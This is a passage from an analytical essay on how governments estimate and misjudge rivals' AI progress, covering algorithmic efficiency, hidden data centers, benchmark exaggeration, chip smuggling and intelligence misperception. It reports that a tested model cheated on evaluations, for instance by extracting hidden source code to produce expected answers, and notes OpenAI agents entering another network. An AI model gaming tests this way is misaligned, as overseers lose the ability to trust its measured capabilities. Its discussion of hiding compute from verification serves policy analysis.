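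Arnold also thinks that China can currently observe American AI development more easily than the United States can observe China's, because American companies have been lax about security, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens more freely. Chinese companies often publish their model weights, which helps the United States learn about finished models, but China may be better placed to learn about unfinished ones.

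Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, once AI development no longer needs to be so centralized. Arnold replies that nobody has built the tools for this and that they might not exist until superintelligence is already close.

### The same chips, a year later

Suppose that American satellites photograph a rival's data center containing 100,000 chips, then photograph it again a year later, and the images show no change. The developer's algorithms will have become more efficient in the meantime, so the same chips can now do what would have taken more chips a year earlier. Outsiders can't tell from the images how many more, even though much depends on the answer.

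Published estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving roughly two to six times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method, looking for models that matched an earlier one with less computation. Its yearly figures ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

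| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the 100,000 chips are worth after a year |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 300,000 chips |
| 6 times | 600,000 chips |
| 10 times | 1 million chips |
| 60 times | 6 million chips |

The last row uses a high figure, though one well inside the range of direct comparisons. It differs from the first row by a factor of 20, although satellite images show the same building in both cases. Even the gap between three times and six times is as large as the error from misjudging the cooling fans. If the rates continued for a second year, the first and last rows would differ by a factor of 400, though no one is likely to sustain the highest rate for that long.

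Estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Matching last year's best model at lower cost may be much easier than building a better one, so large gains in the first may not bring a developer any closer to the second. Gains also seem to depend on the developer's size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of large 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient in very small runs. If that is right, a rival with few chips would gain less from the same ideas than one with many.

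Most of the progress that study measured also came from very few ideas. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of the gains at 2023 levels of computation came from switching from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An estimate based on the average yearly rate may therefore be slightly too high in most years and far too low in the year of a major advance. The transformer was published, but a government might keep the next such advance secret.

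### Uncertainty inside the companies

Suppose that a spy could get the developer's own assessment. It might be less decisive than the government hoped.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it the model's unedited reasoning, a version without the usual safeguards, and answers to questions about risk. METR tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts:

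- If they counted as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, about the same spread as in the efficiency example.

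METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other test results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible for an ordinary new model, but an assessment that relies on the trend is least reliable when the trend is about to break, which is what a rival wants to know.

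It is even harder to measure how much of a company's research AI systems already do. Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models lead, but Claude models also do the rating. A foreign analyst who obtained the figure would have to decide how far to trust those ratings.

### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, assessed only hacking skills. The leading open-weight model on those skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Ahmed (2026) gave a later and more pessimistic assessment of China in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

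| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Chinese and American models on a broad index |
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models on a broad index |
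| Barry | 6 to 7 months | Open-weight and closed models on hacking skills |
| The Business Times, October 2026 | 3 percent | Chinese and American models on LiveBench |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months | Chinese models and their competitors |

The 3 percent figure, from Bloomberg Intelligence, is hard to compare with the others, though it sounds much smaller. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference does not show how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. The Bloomberg report also counted only three Chinese models among the top 15.

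An analyst could get different estimates of a lead in months from the same data and the same index. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind closed ones in 2026. But the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the closed models gained their lead in a few large steps, or if they improved faster than usual in 2026.

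The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, a score of 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. That interval spans almost a year of progress. Averages over many models are more dependable, but a government worried about one rival project might have only one model to judge by.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Suppose that American companies typically use a model internally for three months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one month (the numbers are invented). If the measured gap were seven months, the true gap would be nine. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the true gap would be smaller than the measured one.

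The same gap in months would also be a larger gap in capability during a jump. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would gain a large lead, because China was only about six months behind. A commenter, apparently one of the MAIM paper's authors, replied under the article that accelerating progress could make even that gap large. Seven months of progress at the present pace is about 8 points on Epoch's index. If automated research made progress ten times faster, seven months would bring as much progress as nearly six years do now.

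### Searching for hidden data centers

A state might also have a project that its rivals have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a facility has to be before it escapes detection. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify most of the others, leaving about a million. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But it is easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is, and Epoch had located the data centers that held only about 15 percent of the total. (It was looking only for large ones.)

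Satellites work well down to a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on so small a building.
- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
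- A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

In what may be the only public study of detecting data centers in satellite images, a computer program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of those below. An intelligence agency may do better, and a single study cannot establish the smallest data center that can be detected.

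DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the computers behind the surprise of January 2025 would have fit in a building too small for this method to detect. Training a larger model is harder to hide. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, 10,000 chips would need about 230 days to match Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5, and almost five years to match its estimate for Grok 4. Matching the Grok 4 estimate with 100,000 chips would take about six months. These figures cover only the final training run, and a project to automate AI research would need many more chips to run experiments and the AI researchers.

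Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. A reactor of the kind used on some aircraft carriers could supply that much, so a secret site might not need the public grid. If it did use the grid, its steady demand would resemble that of a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

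A rival could hide a data center underground and might pass off the excavation as a mine. It could even build one underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions. Once finished, it would be very hard to detect, though the ships used to build and maintain it might reveal it. An underground site is probably more practical because it is easier to maintain.

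Besides using satellites, a state can find data centers through the records of companies that supply their chips and other specialized parts. Workers also talk, and some may become informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining these sources with inspections, but expects them to have difficulty detecting a well-hidden site with strong security, or training spread over many small clusters. A state can photograph a rival's territory from orbit without the rival's consent, but several of the other methods require it, including inspections and reading the electricity company's meters.

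Algorithmic progress makes the search harder every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. By then the site could be too small for satellites to find reliably. The most advanced models would presumably need larger sites, but a state that feared a particular dangerous ability would have to search among smaller and smaller buildings.

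A government could run the secret project in a known data center and describe the work as something else, so it might not need to hide a building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations, which ought to arouse suspicion. Claiming to have spent it on running a popular chatbot would be much less suspicious.

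### The case that a jump would be noticed

Delaney thinks a rival would probably notice a jump in time. He expects an intelligence explosion to take months to years, which is still very fast by historical standards. He also expects the early stages to be visible as a developer hands more and more of its research to AI. A sudden leap from an algorithmic discovery is possible, but he thinks it would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

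There is good evidence that AI progress has been steady. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Compute is also concentrated, since a handful of companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked, the biggest data centers took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. A rival whose plan required new data centers of that size could hardly surprise anyone with them. Similarly, according to the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, fully automated research by thousands of AI systems would probably take months and be both "discernible and disruptable".

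This argument is strong for projects that need a lot of new construction, but less reassuring for a capability jump on existing computers. If a company moved half its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, its cooling towers would look the same in satellite images. Customers might notice slower service, or an informant might report the change.

The straight line on Epoch's chart also began with a change of method, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without this method improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the leading models overall. Outsiders learned of the change quickly because OpenAI chose to sell the models. If it had kept them for its own researchers, public scores would have kept rising at roughly the old rate.

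Delaney also sees a risk that China would watch closely and still draw the wrong conclusion. Influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might know exactly what an American laboratory was doing and dismiss it as a dead end.

How easily a rival could detect a jump depends on how long the jump takes, which Delaney puts at months to years. The first three record scores on Epoch's chart came from models released in September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, about three months apart. At that pace, a rival relying on such releases might see seven or eight new results during a two-year jump, which should be enough to recognize the change. During a three-month jump it might see only one, or none if the developer decided not to publish.

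## What governments and companies hide or exaggerate about their AI progress

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from people with a reason to distort it. A company raising money wants to look as if it is winning, while a government that fears sabotage may prefer its country's projects to look slow.

| Who | Reason to appear ahead | Reason to appear behind |
|---|---|---|
| A company seeking capital or contracts | Investors and customers favor the leader | Officials may offer money or lighter rules if a foreign rival seems close |
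| A state in the lead | Prestige, and rivals may hesitate to challenge it | Rivals have less reason to sabotage its projects |
| A state under export controls | The controls look futile, so the rival may drop them | The rival sees no need for tighter controls |

A claim meant for one audience often reaches others. Saddam Hussein wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed and Iran to suspect he hadn't. When an AI company tells investors it is close to AGI, foreign governments hear it too.

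Export controls give Chinese AI companies reasons both to publicize and to hide a shortage of computing power. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have publicly described limited access to computing power. Such complaints might lower expectations or attract help from Beijing, but they also suggest that the controls work, which gives Washington a reason to keep them. If the companies want the controls lifted, complaining goes against their own interest, so their complaints are somewhat more credible than their boasts.

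### Why a threat to strike rewards concealment

A state whose AI project might be attacked can slow the project down, which is what its rival wants, or make it harder to find. Hiding the project is more tempting if the state's leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive, because it lets them keep working toward it.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller divides the ways of averting a preventive attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. A state protects its facilities partly by hiding them and reassures its rivals partly by being open, so it can't maximize both protection and reassurance.

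Concealment also makes honest reassurance less believable. In an invented example, a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, and the rival denies it. A rival without a project would always deny having one, and a rival with a project would do so nine times out of ten, so the denial should lower the government's estimate only to about 28 percent. If lying had such serious consequences that a rival with a project would deny it only two times out of ten, the estimate would fall to about 8 percent. Mueller adds that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions.

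MAIM could destroy some of the evidence it depends on. Outsiders learn a great deal from model releases and research papers, which companies publish largely to attract customers and staff. A government that took the threat of strikes seriously would have reason to stop these releases and papers. In another essay in the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. That seems right as long as companies have to sell their models to pay for research. Their prediction would be less reliable if a government took over the leading project.

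### Civilian uses as a cover

Vaynman and Volpe studied why some technologies are easier to hide than others. *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology.

| | Narrow use | Use throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
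| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to arms control | Warships and aircraft: inspectors might see too much, but states need less inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection, but it reveals little else | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: states need close inspection, and it reveals too much |

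If a weapons program looks like a civilian one, a state can pass off cheating as civilian work, and its rivals need more intrusive inspections to catch it. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and find that states failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in it. They claim only that technology has an effect separate from political hostility, which can also prevent agreements.

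Their 2025 essay puts AI in the dead zone. An inspector can check a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, but checking the purpose of an AI model might require seeing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. A state with no violation to hide might still refuse such an inspection to protect that information, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

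This argument only partly fits the fears behind MAIM. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with military systems disguised as civilian ones. They propose that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and agree to set military AI apart with features such as digital watermarks or separate hardware. But a rival afraid of superintelligence has reason to fear a commercial laboratory too, and watermarks on military AI would not show how close that laboratory was to a capability jump.

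### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" this test with a score of 99.9 percent. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries* that OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared at a press briefing that the AGI era had begun.

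*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that day by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives scores of 99.9 percent with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

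Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning setting. With OpenAI's features and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness.

OpenAI's table compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol took the test with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

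OpenAI had a reasonable case for using its own settings. Five weeks before the launch, its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually discarded its oldest moves too. Changing the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. If they had raised its score by the same factor on the non-public games used for the official score, Sol would have scored about 22 percent. That estimate is rough, but it would have been a fairer number to compare with 99.9.

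For a foreign analyst comparing developers, the score from the standard harness is better. An analyst worried about what Astra could do for its owner should look at the higher score, because the owner would choose the best settings. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester had not found the right settings.

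TNW also says that OpenAI was not hiding anything, and a footnote in the announcement disclosed the changed settings. OpenAI exaggerated through the comparison it made and what it chose to emphasize. The same announcement reported scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. ARC Prize considered Astra a major advance but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

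DeepSeek's claim for V4 was more modest but still somewhat flattering. It put the model three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. Most of the exaggeration about DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure came from commentators, not the company.

### Smuggled chips

The best-documented concealment in AI is the smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips into China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other men with running one such scheme. According to the indictment, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million worth of which went on to China. They allegedly also fabricated documents and set up bogus equipment to pass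 audits. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power smugglers have brought into China. It estimates that by the end of 2025, they had brought in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

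Epoch AI approached the figure from two directions:

- From the export side, it added up indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or unproven allegations and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The resulting median was about 530,000.
- From the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, and allowed for buyers who dealt with no visible seller. The resulting median was about 700,000.

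The detection rate is the biggest uncertainty on the export side. Epoch AI's best guess is that reporters and investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If all the allegations were true, 300,000 H100 equivalents would have been detected, which implies a total of 375,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 3 million at 10 percent.

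Other estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Their agreement counts for less because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

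An analyst who counted only legal imports and domestic production would put China's computing power about a third too low. Even an analyst who included smuggled chips might miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's figures leave out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including estimated access to Western cloud services. It separately estimates that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million, but warns that both figures might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

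Chip smugglers mainly need to deceive American exporters and officials. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, and CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The chips have also gone to many buyers. The smuggling therefore shouldn't be read as a state hiding a superintelligence project. It is good evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips can escape American records, but much weaker evidence that Beijing could gather them in one place unnoticed.

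### Invoking a rival

Companies and officials also use claims about their rivals' progress to argue for lighter or tighter regulation. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI said that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws. A month later, the House Select Committee used the unnamed executive's estimate of a three-month lead to argue for stronger export controls on chips.

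The three-month figure may have been both useful and true, but it was the lowest in circulation. Readers could not check it because they did not know who had supplied it or how.

Talk of a race also affects the rival. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure adversary. He concedes that the American government has little influence over such claims because companies and individuals make them to attract investment. Beijing might take a fundraising pitch for a strategic assessment. A foreign analyst could not safely ignore the pitch, because it might also be a real assessment.

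### What makes a claim believable

A claim is more convincing if it would be hard or risky to make falsely. Khrushchev could announce mass production of missiles with little risk of being caught in a lie, because few people outside the Soviet Union could check. A company that lets outsiders test its model risks being caught if it has exaggerated what the model can do.

Outside tests depend on testers getting the right model. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing results for Llama 4 that came from an internal version. Tests are also better at confirming strength than weakness. A good score on a well-designed test is difficult to fake, but a developer could get a low score by handing over an old model or withholding its best settings. A state that says it is behind therefore has no equally convincing evidence to offer.

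Promises about how a state would use AI are even harder to make believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Like Delaney, they doubt that the usual consequences of breaking a promise would restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Even a large sum of money pledged as a guarantee could become trivial if AI made the country vastly richer. Leaders also change, and may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

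Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible in realistic conditions, because rivals would be unsure whether such dominance was possible or whether the United States was about to achieve it. A promise might then only need to lower rivals' fear enough that an attack no longer seemed worthwhile.

### What open weights reveal

An open-weight release is stronger evidence of a model's abilities than a company's own test scores, because outsiders can choose new tests and try different harnesses. The company also can't substitute a better version for the test or withdraw the model if the results are embarrassing.

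A developer that releases a model's weights shows only the minimum it is capable of, and it may have a better model that it hasn't released. When DeepSeek published V3, for example, it already had an R1-series model that had helped to train V3 and was better at some kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later, but publishing V3's weights did not oblige it to do so.

A model's published weights show a rival how large the model is, but they leave out much else the rival would want to know, such as how many experiments failed along the way, how many chips the company owns and how much of its research is done by AI systems. A state that feared sabotage could let its companies keep publishing ordinary models while it held back one that was good at AI research.

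If a company has published a new model every few months, each a little better than the last, it is less likely to be hiding a large lead, though it could still be hiding a lead of a few months. If it suddenly stopped publishing, the reason would be hard to determine, because it might have made a breakthrough, run short of chips or decided that it could earn more by charging for access.

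## Why analysts and governments make these errors

The times in this table are approximate. They run from the start of the mistaken belief, or from the first estimate that expressed it, to the evidence that overturned it.

| Case | Belief | Reality | Error | Main cause | What corrected it, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Germany was racing to build one | Small civilian program | Overestimate | Known talent, little news | Captured papers, nearly 3 years |
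| Soviet bomb | Most likely in 1953 | Tested in 1949 | Underestimate | Supposed uranium shortage | Radioactive dust, 3 years |
| Missile gap | Hundreds of Soviet ICBMs | Four in mid-1961 | Overestimate | Treating capacity as a forecast | Satellite photographs, 4 years |
| Missile warnings, 1979–1995 | Attack under way | Test data, a bad chip, sunlight, a research rocket | False alarm | Faulty or ambiguous signals | Other sensors or further tracking, minutes |
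| Able Archer 83 | NATO might attack | NATO exercise | Overestimate | Existing fear, one-sided reports | End of the exercise, about 9 days |
| Iraq, 1990 | No bomb until the late 1990s | Much closer | Underestimate | Undetected program | Inspectors and defectors after the war, about a year |
| Iraq, 2002 | Banned weapons and a revived nuclear program | Neither | Overestimate | Fear of another 1991, weak sources | Search of the country, about 2 years |
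| DeepSeek before R1 | No Chinese company so close | About 8 months behind | Underestimate | Neglected public evidence | R1, about 2 months after its forerunner |
| DeepSeek after R1 | Matched OpenAI for $5.6 million | The sum covered one training run | Overestimate | A cost figure out of context | Cost analysis and official tests, up to 8 months |
| AI agents, 2026 | Unknown intruder | OpenAI's own tests | Wrong or missing culprit | Owner did not know | OpenAI's disclosure, 7 to 83 days |

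Two of the underestimates ended with events nobody could overlook, when the Soviets exploded a bomb and DeepSeek released a model. An overestimate is harder to end, because showing that something does not exist can take a very wide search. Satellites had to photograph most of the territory where missiles were likely to be. Scientists had to read German papers in Strasbourg and inspectors had to search Iraq, and both searches became possible only after an invasion.

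The direction of the error does not recur, and neither does the rival's behavior. Khrushchev boasted, Saddam was ambiguous, Stalin's government kept quiet and DeepSeek published its costs. A government that learned to discount its rivals' boasts would have done better in 1959 but no better in 1949. (All these cases are in the table because somebody got them wrong or might have, so they can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals.)

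### Seeing what one expects

Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident of the theory. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognize trick playing cards, such as red spades, than ordinary cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards. CIA analysts similarly kept their uranium figures even though the calcium from Bitterfeld implied a bigger Soviet program than those figures allowed.

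Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Scientists often explain away odd results, and they would make no progress if they dropped a well-supported theory every time they got one. He also thought Winston Churchill had been no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain. Both men fitted each German move into a theory, and Churchill's theory happened to be correct. If Jervis is right, a president can't pick the better of two analysts just by watching how they handle evidence.

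People also count evidence as support for their theory when it would fit another one equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships that were on their way to invade Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, although an invasion fleet would have started on the same course. Purchases of chips and electricity are similarly ambiguous, and someone who already fears a race to automate AI research will see each one as confirmation.

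Jervis suggested that people can keep a belief more easily when contradictory evidence arrives in small pieces than all at once, because they can explain away each piece separately. The early signs of DeepSeek's progress were spread over more than a year, and analysts could read each as one more Chinese start-up doing well. R1's release and the market fall, by contrast, came within a week of each other. If AI systems take over AI research gradually, as Delaney expects, the evidence will reach foreign analysts in small pieces, which are the easiest to explain away.

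### How sure officials are

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true less than 60 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

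Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question mattered. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent, probably because it is easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If this carried over to AI, officials asked for the chance that China was about to automate AI research would overestimate it by about five percentage points, on average.

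The tendency to lean toward yes can reduce alarm as well as increase it. Officials asked whether the Soviets were short of uranium would presumably have leaned toward yes, which would have made them less worried. The survey measured first impressions, and finished intelligence may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

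Group discussion may not correct these errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favor hawkish choices. In a later experiment, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two co-authors (2025) asked people to judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals did, and changed them less when they received new information. The American agencies' failure to revise their main judgments on Iraq before the invasion fits this pattern, though agencies may also have bureaucratic reasons for not revising a published judgment.

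### Mirror-imaging and the purposeful rival

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do and wants what you want. The refugee physicists did this when they imagined themselves in Heisenberg's place. The analysts who used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb did something similar. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews research suggesting that Americans are especially prone to project their own point of view onto others. (Abbe uses "mirror imaging" differently, to mean the matching hostile pictures that two rivals form of each other.) In the case of AI, analysts would be mirror-imaging if they assumed that Beijing must be racing to superintelligence because Silicon Valley is.

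In a survey experiment in China and the United States, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) found that taking the other side's perspective could often lead people toward escalation rather than cooperation. One possible reason is that people who imagine how threatened a rival feels may conclude that it is about to act.

Jervis thought that governments generally see their rivals as more hostile than they are, partly because officials think it is safer to assume the worst. He thought governments also overestimate how centralized and disciplined their rivals are, because they see a rival's final decision but not the bargaining and misunderstandings that produced it. In the late 1880s, American and German representatives in Samoa behaved more provocatively than their governments wanted. Each government tended to assume that its own people were following orders and that the other side's conduct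 was official policy. A foreign government whose network OpenAI's agents had entered would be tempted to assume that the intrusion was official policy too.

### Correcting for the last mistake

Jervis warned that people who remember the past are "condemned to make the opposite mistakes". American analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb, then overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, and in the 1960s underestimated the missile force. They underestimated Iraq in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. Opinion about DeepSeek swung from one error to the other within days.

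Some of this alternation could be chance, since errors can go in only two directions and even random ones would switch about half the time. Iraq is the best evidence for overcorrection, because some analysts in that case openly feared repeating the mistake of 1991. The same fear could affect estimates of Chinese AI, since officials embarrassed by DeepSeek will not want to miss the next advance.

### Budgets, dissent and separated experts

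Organizations also introduce errors. Jervis observed that people in an agency tend to see the world in ways that make the agency important, which fits the Air Force's missile forecasts well. Allen Dulles claimed that the CIA was free of this problem because it had no weapons to buy. Jervis replied that the CIA had an interest in a world where espionage and covert action mattered. That may be true, but it does little to explain the CIA's own high missile forecasts, because spies would have been just as useful against a Soviet Union with few missiles.

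The Commerce Department uses CAISI to measure how far Chinese AI models lag, and it also runs the export controls meant to make them lag. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a large gap suggests that the controls work, while a small one is an argument for tightening them.

A summary can leave out dissent even when everyone has recorded it properly. The key judgments on Iraq did not show how little the CIA and the Energy Department agreed on their reasons, and an estimate of a rival's AI could go wrong in the same way. For example, one agency might expect a capability jump within a year because of the rival's chips, while another expects it because of the rival's algorithms, and each rejects the other's argument. Readers of a one-page summary would see only that both agencies expect the jump within a year.

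Secrecy makes such problems worse by keeping information from people who could use it. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short, the army commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was preoccupied with sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Washington wrongly believed he had seen the decoded Japanese messages that would have made the warning clear. Similarly, RAND's analysts had no access to the lower missile estimates, and the Army's rocket experts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

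The AI experts whom governments most need work outside government. The Cipher Brief article on DeepSeek says that American intelligence officers face "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they can contact American companies directly, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. It also says that most intelligence resources still go to traditional threats. The article is an opinion piece that argues for looser rules, but if they are accurate, its claims would help explain why a company whose methods were public could surprise officials. Some contact does take place. OpenAI, for example, told officials how far ahead it thought it was, though this was a company's account of its own success.

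Subordinates also learn what their leaders want to hear. KGB officers in London reported signs of an attack they did not themselves expect, and American analysts never wrote a paper on whether Saddam might have disarmed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. If the government adopted such a plan, an analyst who reported that China was not racing would undermine one of the main arguments for it. Even mild pressure, as there apparently was at the CIA, could discourage analysts from writing that report.

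### What China and the United States think the other wants

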